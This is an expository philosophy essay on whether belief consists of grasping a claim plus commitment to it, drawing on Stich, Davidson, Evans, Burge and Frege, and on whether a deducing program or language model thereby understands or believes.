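# Understanding and Commitment in Belief, and Whether a System That Deduces Understands

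## The two questions and the terms they need

Belief, as philosophers use the word, is the attitude of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, and a person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about what more believing involves. On one account, it requires both a grasp of the claim and a commitment to it. A separate dispute is about whether a computer that can draw conclusions from what it has in memory thereby understands any of it or only rearranges symbols. The two disputes share most of their vocabulary, so it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

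### One claim in five places

Take the claim "the bridge is closed".

A city's traffic database has a row for the bridge, with "closed" in the status column. The row stores the claim, meaning that it keeps a mark somebody can fetch later. It also represents the closure, because the mark stands for a state of affairs, at least for the clerks who set up the table. The database could also store something that represents nothing, such as a string of random characters in the same column.

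A route-planning program has the same entry. It also has the fact that the number 14 bus crosses this bridge and a rule that any bus whose route crosses a closed bridge must take the diversion. The program derives from these that the 14 must take the diversion. This is deduction, which means deriving a conclusion that must be true if the premises are.

An actor in a play says, "The bridge is closed!" He knows what the line means and could explain why it is bad news for the characters who are trying to get home, but he does not think that any bridge is closed. He understands the claim without believing it.

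A commuter reads a notice at the bus stop saying that the bridge is closed, and believes it. She leaves home earlier, warns a colleague, and would be surprised to see traffic on the bridge. If the colleague asked how she knew, she would owe him some sort of answer.

Finally, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer requests) prints "The bridge is closed, so the 14 will take the diversion." The commuter could have said the same words, and the program could have made the same inference. Much of the debate is about which of the other four cases the model most resembles.

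### Propositions, attitudes and conditions

The row, the actor and the commuter have a proposition in common. A proposition is what somebody says or thinks to be the case, and it can be true or false whoever says or thinks it. Here the proposition is that the bridge is closed, which a German notice reading "Die Brücke ist gesperrt" also expresses. An attitude is a stance that someone takes toward a proposition. The commuter believes that the bridge is closed, her neighbour doubts it, and the ferry operator hopes it is. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes. *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (van der Schaar, 2018) traces the term to Bertrand Russell in 1918.

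The verb "believe" can mislead here because in English it often signals doubt. Marcus, in *‘Belief’ and Belief*, separates two uses. "I believe it's closed, but I'm not sure" expresses a weak state, in which the speaker knows that her evidence falls short. "She walked because she believed the bridge was closed", said by someone who knows that it was open, attributes a mistake to her but no doubt. Taking a claim to be true is belief in this second, unhedged sense.

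A necessary condition for something is one it cannot do without, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. A closed bridge is sufficient to force the 14 off its usual route, but it is not necessary, since a burst water main on the approach road would also do it. Fuel is necessary for the 14 to run but not sufficient. Philosophers who hold that a false belief is, as such, defective have stated a necessary condition for belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is not a full account of what belief is. Similarly, if every believer draws inferences, then drawing inferences is necessary for belief, but that would not settle whether a machine that draws inferences has beliefs.

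### The two-part account

The account that divides belief into grasp and commitment comes to six premises.

1. To believe a claim is to take it as true.
2. Nobody can take as true a claim of which they have no grasp.
3. Grasp of a claim shows in inferential connections: what the thinker would conclude from it, and what she would count for or against it.
4. A thinker can grasp a claim without believing it.
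5. What belief adds to grasp is commitment.
6. Commitment shows in a cost of revision, meaning what the thinker loses or must rework on giving the claim up.

These six premises come from different literatures and should not all be attributed to a single author. Marcus comes closest to joining the two parts. He describes a view on which human belief exercises the ability to grasp a proposition, and the believer understands that she must accept whatever follows from what she believes and reject whatever is incompatible with it. He means this for adult humans only. A dog that goes to the door because it believes its owner is home has a belief in another sense of the word. Marcus's commitment is a norm that binds the believer, not a measure of how hard it would be to make her give up the claim.

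Premise 1 is the textbook definition, but it is too loose to distinguish belief from other attitudes. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, observes that accepting, assuming and imagining also represent a claim as true. A lawyer, for example, may accept in the courtroom that his client is innocent without believing it. For Singh, belief differs because the representation amounts to a commitment to the claim's truth, which is premise 5. He adds that philosophers have often endorsed this idea in passing but rarely explored it in detail. The separation in premise 4 is older. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, described judging as acknowledging the truth of a thought, which leaves room for someone to consider a thought without judging it true.

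Mosterín (2002) defends the second premise in *Acceptance Without Belief*. He writes that one cannot believe what one cannot understand, but one can accept it, which means voluntarily deciding to proceed as if it were so. His example is the doctrine of the Trinity, which he says the bishops at Nicaea had to accept and could not have believed. The example exposes an ambiguity in "taking as true". If the phrase covers acceptance, then Mosterín's bishops took as true something they did not grasp, and premise 2 is false. Premise 2 therefore needs the narrow reading, on which only belief counts as taking as true. But on that reading, premise 1 is barely informative until premise 5 explains what taking something as true in the narrow sense involves.

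Even so, not everyone would grant premise 2. In *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber says that people believe things they only half understand, mainly on the authority of whoever told them. Robert Stalnaker's example of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" suggests a compromise. The child at first says the words without really understanding them and eventually comes to understand the fact as an adult does. Stalnaker thinks that at some point in between, it is best to say that the child "half" believes it. If grasp comes in degrees like this, premise 2 is safest in the weak form given above, which rules out belief only where there is no grasp at all.

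Premise 3 borrows the idea of inferential integration, a state's readiness to combine with many others in drawing conclusions and to be changed by them. Stephen Stich used it as a criterion for belief itself. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* objects that our mental states meet such conditions only imperfectly, and proposes an account of belief based on action instead. The two-part account treats integration as part of understanding rather than belief. Whether this avoids the objection depends on how much integration one requires.

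Premise 6 draws on work about how beliefs change. W. V. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a web in which revising a belief near the middle requires changing more of the others than revising one near the edge. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, use this picture to distinguish how strongly someone holds a claim from how much else they would have to revise if it turned out to be false. *Belief Revision and Epistemic Value* combines integration with entrenchment (roughly, how reluctant a thinker would be to give up each belief), but treats both as factors in how much new information should change a thinker's beliefs, not as components of belief itself.

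Two observers can give the same answer now but differ in how much that answer resists new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) illustrates this with a coin. If the observers start with no preference among the coin's possible biases, each one's probability of heads on the next toss is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. The first has seen one head in two tosses, which gives 2/4, and the second has seen twenty heads in forty, which gives 21/42, so both say 0.5. If each then sees another head, the first moves to 3/5, or 0.6, and the second moves to 22/43, about 0.51.

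Commitment, then, can mean either a norm of answering for what one claims or the strength with which a claim resists being given up. A cost of revision sounds much more like the second, and it can be tiny. Sokol and her co-authors mention the belief that a friend still lives in Germany, which most of us would readily drop on hearing that the friend had moved. The commuter's belief about the bridge looks much the same, since revising it changes her morning only slightly. Either premise 6 counts costs that small, or it is false of many ordinary beliefs.

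The word "shows" in premises 3 and 6 is also ambiguous. Inferential connections might be what grasp consists in, or only a sign of it, as a fever is a sign of infection. The difference seldom matters with people, but it matters a great deal with the route-planning program, because a sign can be present without the thing it usually indicates.

### Whether deducing is understanding

The question about machines is whether the ability to deduce is enough for understanding, given that representation alone is not. Hardly anyone thinks the database row understands anything, but people disagree about whether the program does.

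The common answer is no. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky expects most of us to say that a machine that seems to think has to obey its commands "without any idea of what's happening". John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols he cannot read, is the best-known argument for this answer. The case for yes starts from premise 3. If grasping a claim consists in being able to connect it with others, the program has made a start, since it connects the closure of the bridge with the route of the 14. But the start is very small, because the program cannot deduce what the closure means for a pedestrian or for a boat that needs to pass underneath. "A capacity to deduce" covers anything from one rule about buses to the thousands of things the commuter could work out, and an argument that is plausible at one end of that range may be hopeless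 at the other. The answer also depends on whether the program is supposed to understand this one claim, bridges, or English.

If the answer is yes, the program can understand the claim that the bridge is closed without believing it. Suppose a planner who thinks the bridge is open enters the claim to find out what a flood would do to the bus network. The program derives every diversion correctly, so by that answer it understands the claim, but nothing in its workings amounts to taking the claim as true. Mathematicians often deduce from claims they don't believe. To prove that the square root of two is not a fraction, they assume that it is one and deduce until they reach a contradiction. Mosterín uses such proofs as a routine case of accepting the contradictory of what one believes. Deducing from a claim is therefore not, by itself, evidence of believing it.

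On the two-part account, belief requires both grasp and commitment. A yes to the question about machines would mean that deduction is enough for grasp. Showing that it is enough for belief would take another argument, from deduction to commitment. That argument is perhaps stronger when the program runs live and its output sends real buses round the diversion, although one could still say that the program merely uses the claim as a premise for a purpose, which is acceptance. A no would mean that deduction is not enough for understanding, but a system that deduces might still understand on some other basis.

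### What kind of thing a belief is

How we judge the program also depends on what we think beliefs are. Many philosophers take a belief to be an inner representation that plays the right part in a thinker's reasoning and planning. A row that no process consults doesn't meet this standard, though the program's entry comes closer. Fred Dretske held that a state represents a condition when it belongs to a subsystem whose function is to enter that state only if the condition holds. On this view, a row wired to a sensor on the barrier might represent the closure with no clerk involved. Dretske thought belief also required an integrated set of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour.

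Dispositionalists care less about what is inside the believer. On their view, to believe that the bridge is closed is to be disposed to agree that it is, to plan around it, and to be surprised by traffic on it. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that someone who sincerely endorses a claim does not fully believe it unless they also live accordingly. A driver who insists that the bridge is closed but heads for it every morning would not fully believe what he says.

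For interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett, a system believes something if attributing beliefs and desires to it captures a pattern in behaviour that would otherwise be hard to predict. Dennett accepted that, on this view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test a similar idea. They infer a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, read it as a degree of belief, and check whether it predicts how the model will respond to new prompts. They conclude that this description is useful for highly capable models. That result will impress an interpretationist, but someone who thinks beliefs are inner representations will want to know what produces the pattern.

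According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, the older literature mostly assumed that thermostats and chess computers have beliefs only on strongly dispositional views, and language models make that assumption harder to maintain. The two-part account does not require a choice among the three views, because grasp and commitment could be inner states, dispositions, or patterns that an interpreter finds.

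### What a language model has to work with

A language model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that actually followed. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using example answers, ratings of answers, and tasks with checkable results. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The model writes by producing one token, adding it to the text so far, and running again. Anything it retained from training about a city's bridges is in the weights, but news that a bridge closed this morning can reach it only through the current conversation, as part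 of a user's message, a web page fetched by a search tool, the standing instructions known as a system prompt, or a saved summary of earlier chats. Information in the weights can conflict with information in the conversation, and Sokol and her co-authors cite work in which models were inconsistent about which they followed.

Suppose a user replies that she has just driven across the bridge, and the model prints "You're right, the bridge is open." Has it given up a belief? *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) distinguishes three things that may have happened: the model may have recomputed its response, changed its role in the conversation, or changed an internal commitment. The printed sentence is the same in each case. The user's reply does not change the model's weights, so any commitment that changed existed only within the conversation.

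## What it takes for a belief to be connected to other beliefs

Premise 3 of the two-part account ties grasping a claim to inferential connections but leaves open how many connections a thinker needs and which ones. Stephen Stich's case of Mrs. T is a good place to start because she has lost almost all of hers.

### Mrs. T

Mrs. T worked for Stich's family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still told the story and explained how it had affected politics at the time. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot recent things, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually what a president does and who George Washington was.

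Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, reconstructs a conversation with Mrs. T from some weeks before her death. She says that McKinley was assassinated, but she doesn't remember whether he is alive or dead. She doesn't know what an assassination is or what dying is, and she cannot say whether she has died herself. When asked again what happened to McKinley, she gives the same answer.

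Does she believe that McKinley was assassinated? Just about everyone Stich asked said no. The argument behind that answer is short.

1. Mrs. T no longer has any idea what an assassination is, or how being dead differs from being alive.
2. Nobody can believe that McKinley was assassinated without some idea of both.
3. So Mrs. T does not believe that McKinley was assassinated.

Stich uses this conclusion against the theory that a belief is a sentence stored in the brain and that its causal potential determines which belief it is. Causal potential means what the sentence would lead to in combination with other stored sentences, with perception and with behaviour. Stich supposes that the illness erased the other sentences but left "McKinley was assassinated" untouched. Its causal potential would then be unchanged, since she would conclude at once that McKinley was dead if the other sentences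 were restored. The theory therefore implies that she still believes he was assassinated. Stich concludes that whether someone has a belief, in the ordinary sense, also depends on what else they believe at the time.

A defender of the theory can accept the implication and say that Mrs. T keeps her belief but has lost the chance to use it. Stich's example of Paul makes this hard to maintain. By a strange accident, Paul's memory acquires one sentence from the physics of the distant future. If he had the rest of the future physicists' theory, the sentence would play the same role in his thinking as it does in theirs. He sometimes even says it aloud. Yet it seems wrong to say that Paul shares the physicists' belief, even though he would share it if he learned the physics.

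A more modest reply is that Mrs. T keeps a remnant of the belief. Her answer isn't random, since she gives it to the right question and refers to McKinley as "he". Perhaps she believes that something called assassination happened to somebody called McKinley. This is hard to rule out, but that belief is much less specific than the one she held in 1901, because it doesn't imply that anyone died. Her having this belief is also compatible with the argument's conclusion. Stich declines to say what the content of her remaining state is, because he thinks the question makes no sense until someone defines "content".

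The first premise may not be true of real patients. Someone who can't say what dying is may have failed to retrieve the information rather than lost it, and might still be upset at a funeral. Stich stipulates that this isn't the case for Mrs. T, so she is partly invented. He also concedes that people's judgements about what an imagined person believes change with the wording of the question, and says he would be very uncomfortable resting his case on them alone.

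The story doesn't determine when the belief disappeared. A person who has forgotten what the Senate is can surely still believe that somebody murdered a president. A person who has forgotten what death is apparently can't, but there are many stages of forgetting in between. Stalnaker's child, who half believes that Daddy is a doctor, passes through similar stages in reverse.

### States that store information without being beliefs

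Mrs. T's sentence is ready to combine with others but has almost nothing to combine with. Some states in a healthy mind have the reverse problem, because there are plenty of beliefs around them but they don't readily combine with those beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called psychological states "subdoxastic" if they help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

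One of his examples comes from experiments on vision by Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one copy to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw a flat pattern. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of or behind the rest. The viewers came to believe that some dots looked nearer than others, but they couldn't say why. Something in the visual system must have registered the size of the shift, yet we would hardly say the viewers had a belief about it. Similarly, most speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical, presumably with the help of some stored information about grammar, but they can't state the rule.

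Stich thinks such states lack two marks of belief, access to consciousness and inferential integration. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will usually say so when asked, and will be aware of it when she turns her attention to it. Stich allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis by requiring this access only when no mechanism is blocking it. Beliefs are inferentially integrated in that, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other.

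Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain grammatical rule, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if the part of her mind that processes language stores this rule, she will not conclude from that alone that Chomsky is mistaken. She would easily draw the conclusion if she read about the rule in a journal and believed it. Such states are also isolated from what a person believes. A reading on a test instrument could convince one of Julesz's viewers that the dots on his two retinas were out of line, but it probably couldn't put his visual system into the state that registers this.

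The two marks usually go together, but an experiment by E. H. Hess suggests that one can occur without the other. Hess showed men two photographs of a girl that were nearly identical, except that her pupils were enlarged in one. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had pointed them out, so it isn't clear that they lacked access to the information. Stich still denies that they had a belief about the pupils, because the information was isolated from their other beliefs. For example, a man who noticed that her earlobes were also larger in that photograph would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features were larger.

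Gilbert Harman, by contrast, held that perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever someone uses as a premise in inference is a belief. It follows that retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich thinks Harman may well be right about the inference, but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. What matters to him is the range of inferences a state can take part in, and a visual state that can lead only to beliefs about apparent depth has a very narrow range.

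In a post also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Declan Smithies argues that access is what counts. He imagines someone who is disposed to judge that the grammatical rule holds but not to draw the conclusion about Chomsky. This person seems irrational, and only beliefs can make a person irrational in that way, so Smithies counts the state as a belief despite its isolation. He then imagines someone who draws the conclusion but is not disposed to judge that the rule holds. She seems irrational too, because from her own point of view she has no reason for the conclusion, and Smithies says she doesn't believe the rule.

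The first example shows that someone can have a belief despite missing an inference, but not that someone can have one without making any inferences. Mrs. T is disposed to say that McKinley was assassinated whenever someone asks. If her answer expresses a judgement, then on Smithies's account she believes it. If it doesn't, the obvious explanation is that she no longer grasps what she is saying. So when we ask what counts as judging, we again have to ask how much connection to other beliefs is needed.

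His second example can also be set against a competing one. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final in which Roger Federer played three backhands down the line to hold Rafael Nadal on one side, then attacked the other. The plan drew on what Federer knew of Nadal's speed, his own abilities and the flight of the ball, and unfolded too fast for conscious deliberation. The paper counts the states that guided him as beliefs because they combined so much information. That is plausible for Federer's states but not for the stored rule of grammar, and the difference seems to be how far each is integrated with other information.

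### Why one belief requires others

Gareth Evans and Donald Davidson each offered an explanation of why beliefs have to be connected to other beliefs.

Evans proposed the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is F, she must also be able to think that *a* is G for any property G she has a conception of, and that *b* is F for any object *b* she can think about. For example, a commuter who can think that the bridge is closed and that the library is old must also be able to think that the bridge is old and that the library is closed. Evans's reason was that a thought uses separate abilities, such as the ability to think of the bridge and the knowledge of what it is for something to be closed. Someone who could think only of this one bridge as closed wouldn't know what it is for something to be closed. Evans allowed an exception for combinations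 that make no sense, such as the thought that the number seven is closed.

Jerry Fodor used similar examples to support a claim about how minds in fact work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Fodor explained this by supposing that our representations have parts that can be recombined. Evans's constraint, by contrast, is a condition on having the thought at all. Mrs. T could presumably repeat "Garfield was assassinated" after someone, but she could not think this of Garfield or of McKinley, because she doesn't know what it would be for anyone to be assassinated.

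The constraint concerns what someone can think, whether or not she believes it. The actor who says "The bridge is closed!" satisfies it just as the commuter does. This fits the two-part account, though the constraint by itself doesn't require anyone to draw an inference.

Davidson held that a belief is identified by its place in a pattern of other beliefs, because the pattern determines what the belief is about. This view is known as holism about belief. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), he asks how sure we are that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. The earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a very hot star, and he questions whether it is certain that someone who believed nothing like this was thinking of the earth. He also says that even to wonder whether a gun is loaded, one must have beliefs such as that a gun is a weapon and that it is a fairly durable object. He didn't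 think there was a particular list of beliefs that everyone needed, but he did think there had to be a great many, most of them true, so a creature could not have only one belief.

Another of Stich's examples suggests that a belief's connections to other beliefs don't fully determine which belief it is. Tom, an uninterested American of our own time, knows Dwight Eisenhower only as "Ike" and remembers that he was in politics and the military, played golf a lot and muddled his words. Dick, an equally uninterested Victorian, remembers the same facts about Reginald Angell-James, an invented public figure whom everyone also called "Ike". The two patterns of belief match perfectly, yet most of the people Stich asked were inclined to say that Tom and Dick have different beliefs, since one is about Eisenhower and the other about Angell-James. What a belief is about seems to depend partly on where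 the believer's information came from. Davidson himself came to stress links with the world and with other people. *Davidson on Believers* (Roskies, 2015) explains that, on this later view, two people's interaction with the same object helps to settle what each of them is thinking about.

### Which connections, and whether people can share a belief

The strictest version of the condition would require a belief to be integrated with all of the thinker's other beliefs, and hardly any belief would meet it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* illustrates this with spelling. Many people can't think of a four-letter English word ending in "eny", but anyone who can spell will spell "deny" correctly if asked. They can also spell "many", "tiny", "pony" and "puny". So they have the information that every vowel fits before "ny" in some four-letter word, but they can't put it together until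 someone points it out. Neil Levy has argued that implicit biases are not beliefs because their role in inference is patchy. The paper replies that ordinary beliefs are patchy too, and that a reasonable condition can require integration only with enough of the thinker's other beliefs.

Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed, among other things, to conclude that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house. The list has no natural end, so nobody could have worked through it all in advance. If believing something means having most of these dispositions, a person can lack almost any one of them and still believe it.

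Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue in *Holism* (1992) that this sort of vagueness leads to trouble. Their objection is roughly as follows. Suppose a belief's connections make it the belief it is. If no principle separates the connections that matter from the others, then they all matter. But no two people have exactly the same beliefs, so none of their connections match exactly, and no two people ever share a belief. The commuter and her colleague could not agree or disagree about whether the bridge was closed. Each time the commuter learned anything, however trivial, she would lose all her old beliefs and acquire new ones. Psychologists couldn't generalise about people who believe a given thing, because no more than one person would ever believe it.

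The weaker of two obvious replies is that people's beliefs need only be similar. Fodor and Lepore answer that we would normally measure the similarity of two sets of beliefs by counting the beliefs they have in common, which assumes that people can share some beliefs exactly.

The better reply is that a belief can need some connections to other beliefs without being identified by all of its connections. Every citizen is a citizen of some country, but it doesn't follow that all citizens belong to the same one. Likewise, everyone who believes that the bridge is closed may need some further beliefs about bridges, even if there is no particular one they all need. There is also no sharp line between enough connections and too few, but that doesn't mean every connection counts, just as the lack of a sharp line between a few grains and a heap doesn't mean every grain counts. This leaves open what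 two people's beliefs have in common when they agree. The example of Tom and Dick suggests part of an answer, which is that both beliefs are about the same bridge.

Our ordinary judgements fit this view better than they fit a demand for exact matching. Stich (1983) imagines someone telling Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and a sighted person that there is a cat in the next room. Very different things could lead each of them to such a belief, yet it is natural to say that they now believe the same thing. He also imagines future scientists who have a radically different theory of hydrogen but say, as we might, that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen. Stich finds that most people want to say both that these scientists share our belief and that they don't. People evidently expect more overlap for some purposes than for others.

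### Divided minds

The spelling example could be a mere failure to search memory well. David Lewis described a more serious division in his own mind in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but the three cannot all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions. He never drew the absurd conclusions that follow from all three together. When he finally considered them together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

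It would be strange to say that Lewis had believed none of these things, since he could presumably have given directions based on any of them. A belief can therefore be cut off from other beliefs that bear directly on it, provided it is connected with enough others. A supporter of the strict condition might reply that Lewis could always have combined his beliefs by attending to them, whereas no amount of attention would connect the linguist's stored rule with her views on Chomsky. That difference is real, but *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* points out a problem with the strict condition. If the mind consists entirely of separate modules, as Peter Carruthers argues, then a condition that forbids built-in barriers implies that nobody has any beliefs.

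In *Seeing and Believing* (2008), Andy Egan argues that a divided mind can even be an advantage for thinkers who form some beliefs automatically, for instance through perception, before they can check them. A false belief of this kind would immediately affect everything else in a perfectly unified mind, but in a divided mind it affects only one fragment for a while, and the other fragments can help correct it.

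Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that human memory is divided in this way. They propose that the mind removes contradictions within a fragment but not necessarily between fragments, and that it can store the same belief in several of them. Part of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, experimenters ring the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room and hears the bell, it salivates again. Researchers have seen responses come back in this way even after 160 trials without the reward. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by supposing that the dog had a copy of the belief stored for the first room, which the training in the second room left unchanged.

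The explanation is plausible, but salivating at a bell is a poor example of belief by Stich's two tests. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that anyone who prefers a stricter use of "belief" can read "information" instead. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the mind stores information in fragments than that it stores beliefs that way. Lewis's example of the street and railway is a clearer case of belief, but it is one man's report about himself.

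If beliefs only have to connect within a fragment, a fragment presumably needs a minimum size. Otherwise, the sentence about McKinley could be treated as a fragment on its own, and Mrs. T would still count as believing it. Lewis's example doesn't support fragments that small, since each of his beliefs belonged to a reasonable working knowledge of Princeton.

### Animals and infants

Davidson used holism against the idea that animals have beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up a tree. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believed the cat was up there. Davidson asked what could make the dog's belief a belief about a tree. A creature that thinks of something as a tree should have many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn. The dog has no such beliefs, or at least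 we have no reason to think it does.

The dog may, however, have a pattern of its own. It might treat trees as places where cats go and dogs can't follow, wait at the bottom, and give up when it sees the cat on a wall. The pattern would be small, and "tree" might be a misleading word for what the dog has in mind. But our inability to report a belief in English is not evidence that there is no belief. Stich makes a similar point about his future scientists, who have beliefs we have no words for.

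Davidson's main argument, which doesn't depend on the pattern, is that a believer needs the concept of belief and that only a creature with language can have it. Roskies replies with evidence from children. Most developmental psychologists think that children under about four lack a full concept of belief, because in tests they fail to predict what someone with a false belief will do. Yet two-year-olds say what they think and want. Other experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk, though researchers dispute this. Whichever group is right, one of Davidson's two claims looks false on this full reading of "the concept of belief".

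Davidson also suggested surprise as a behavioural sign, because he took it to involve realising that one's belief was wrong. Roskies cites experiments by Karen Wynn (1992), who showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy there. When she lowered the screen, infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. A defender of Davidson can say that looking longer shows only that the infants expected something else, not that they recognised their expectation as mistaken.

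The experiment also bears on integration, because the infant has to combine what it saw first with what it saw later. But the result doesn't show that the infant's expectation could combine with anything outside object tracking, and Stich denied that visual states are beliefs because they lack such wider connections. An adult dog that adjusts its search to what it has learned about cats, gates and its owner's habits may have a stronger claim to having beliefs.

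### Believing what one only half understands

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what could be wrong with his thigh.

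Burge holds that the man falsely believed he had arthritis in his thigh. If so, he had a belief about arthritis despite getting its definition wrong. The man takes himself to have been wrong about arthritis, and he relies on the doctor to know what the word means. He doesn't claim that he meant something else, which counts against the objection that his belief was true by a private notion that covered thighs as well. Burge adds that if the same man, with the same physical history, had grown up among people who used the word for ailments of the thigh too, his belief would have been different. Part of what he believes depends on how other people use the word.

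The arthritis example is a serious objection to any condition that requires a believer to make a particular inference, even one that follows from a definition. It is no objection to requiring some connections, since the patient has plenty. Nor does it show that Mrs. T believes McKinley was assassinated. She could believe this if relying on other people's use of a word were enough, but the patient does more than that. He knows that arthritis is a painful condition of the joints and wants to find out more, whereas Mrs. T no longer knows even what sort of thing an assassination is.

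Dan Sperber's cases lie between these two. In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997), he describes a schoolgirl whose teacher tells her that there are male and female plants. She knows roughly how male and female animals differ, but she can't see a similar difference in plants. She believes what she heard because she trusts the teacher. On Sperber's account, her belief that what the teacher said is true is well connected, but it contains a representation of something she only partly understands. Stich (1983) gives the similar example of his eight-year-old son, who asserted that E = mc². Stich thought the boy's belief was radically different from the one the boy would express with the same formula if he later studied physics.

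Mosterín would probably say that the girl accepts the claim about plants without believing it. That seems too strict, because she can already infer from it that some plants are female, and she might ask which flowers in the garden are. She has a small part of a botanist's understanding and gains more with each lesson. If she does believe the claim, then a person can believe something without fully understanding it, and the condition must allow for degrees. None of these cases shows that a person can believe something with no understanding of it. Someone who merely repeats a teacher's sentence in a foreign language may well believe that the sentence is true, but that is a belief about the sentence.

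Partial understanding also affects what could change the girl's mind. She doesn't know what it would look like for a plant to be male or female, so little that she notices about plants would seem to her to count against the claim. She may therefore believe it firmly until she stops trusting the teacher or learns some botany.

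## Understanding a claim without accepting it

The schoolgirl in Sperber's example believes something she only half understands. Premise 4 of the two-part account concerns the opposite case, a thinker who understands a claim without believing it. So far the premise has been supported mainly by the example of the actor, but Gottlob Frege had a more general argument for it. Some psychologists think the premise is false because, in their view, people can't help believing what they understand, if only for a moment.

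### Grasping, judging and asserting

In *The Thought* (1918), Frege distinguished between grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it, which is making the judgement known to others. He used "thought" for what this text calls a proposition. If the notice at the bus stop reads "The bridge is closed", someone who asks "Is the bridge closed?" has grasped the thought it expresses, since the answer "yes" is enough to assert that thought, but she hasn't judged it to be true. A commuter who believes the notice and tells nobody has judged the thought to be true without asserting it.

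Conditional sentences give Frege his best argument. Suppose the commuter says to her colleague, "If the bridge is closed, the bus is late." She asserts the whole sentence, but she doesn't assert that the bridge is closed, and she may be sure that it is open. Still, she has to understand the first clause to mean anything by the sentence. Her colleague then hears that the bridge is closed and concludes that the bus is late.

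1. If the bridge is closed, the bus is late.
2. The bridge is closed.
3. So the bus is late.

The argument works only if "the bridge is closed" means the same in both of the first two lines. The colleague asserts it in line 2 but not in line 1. If asserting were part of what the words mean, their meaning would change between the lines, and the argument would be no better than one that uses "bank" for the side of a river in one line and for a lender in the next. The argument is plainly good, so asserting must be something a speaker does with a content and not part of the content. No added word can make a sentence an assertion either. An actor who says "It is true that the bridge is closed" asserts no more than one who says "The bridge is closed."

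Frege's argument shows that a claim has the same content whether or not anyone accepts it, but not what happens in a person's head when he reads the first clause of a conditional. A psychologist could accept everything Frege says about content and still hold that each reader believes the clause for an instant before taking the "if" into account. Logic alone can't rule this out, though it would be strange, because someone who reads "Either the bridge is closed or it is open" would briefly believe two incompatible things.

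### Deducing from a claim one rejects

The proof that the square root of two is not a fraction shows how far a reasoner can get with a claim she rejects.

1. Suppose that √2 = *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* are whole numbers with no common factor. (Any fraction can be reduced to this form.)
2. Squaring both sides and multiplying by *q*² gives *p*² = 2*q*². So *p*² is even, and therefore *p* is even, because the square of an odd number is odd.
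3. Since *p* is even, it equals 2*r* for some whole number *r*. Then 4*r*² = 2*q*², so *q*² = 2*r*², and *q* is even as well.
4. So *p* and *q* are both divisible by two, although line 1 says that they have no common factor.
5. Therefore √2 is not a fraction.

A mathematician who teaches this proof every year knows that line 1 is false before she writes it. She also doesn't believe that *p* is even, since she thinks there is no such number. Yet she draws the same conclusions that someone who believed line 1 would have to draw, so her deductions aren't evidence that she believes it. At most they show that she believes the weaker claim that if √2 were such a fraction, *p* would be even.

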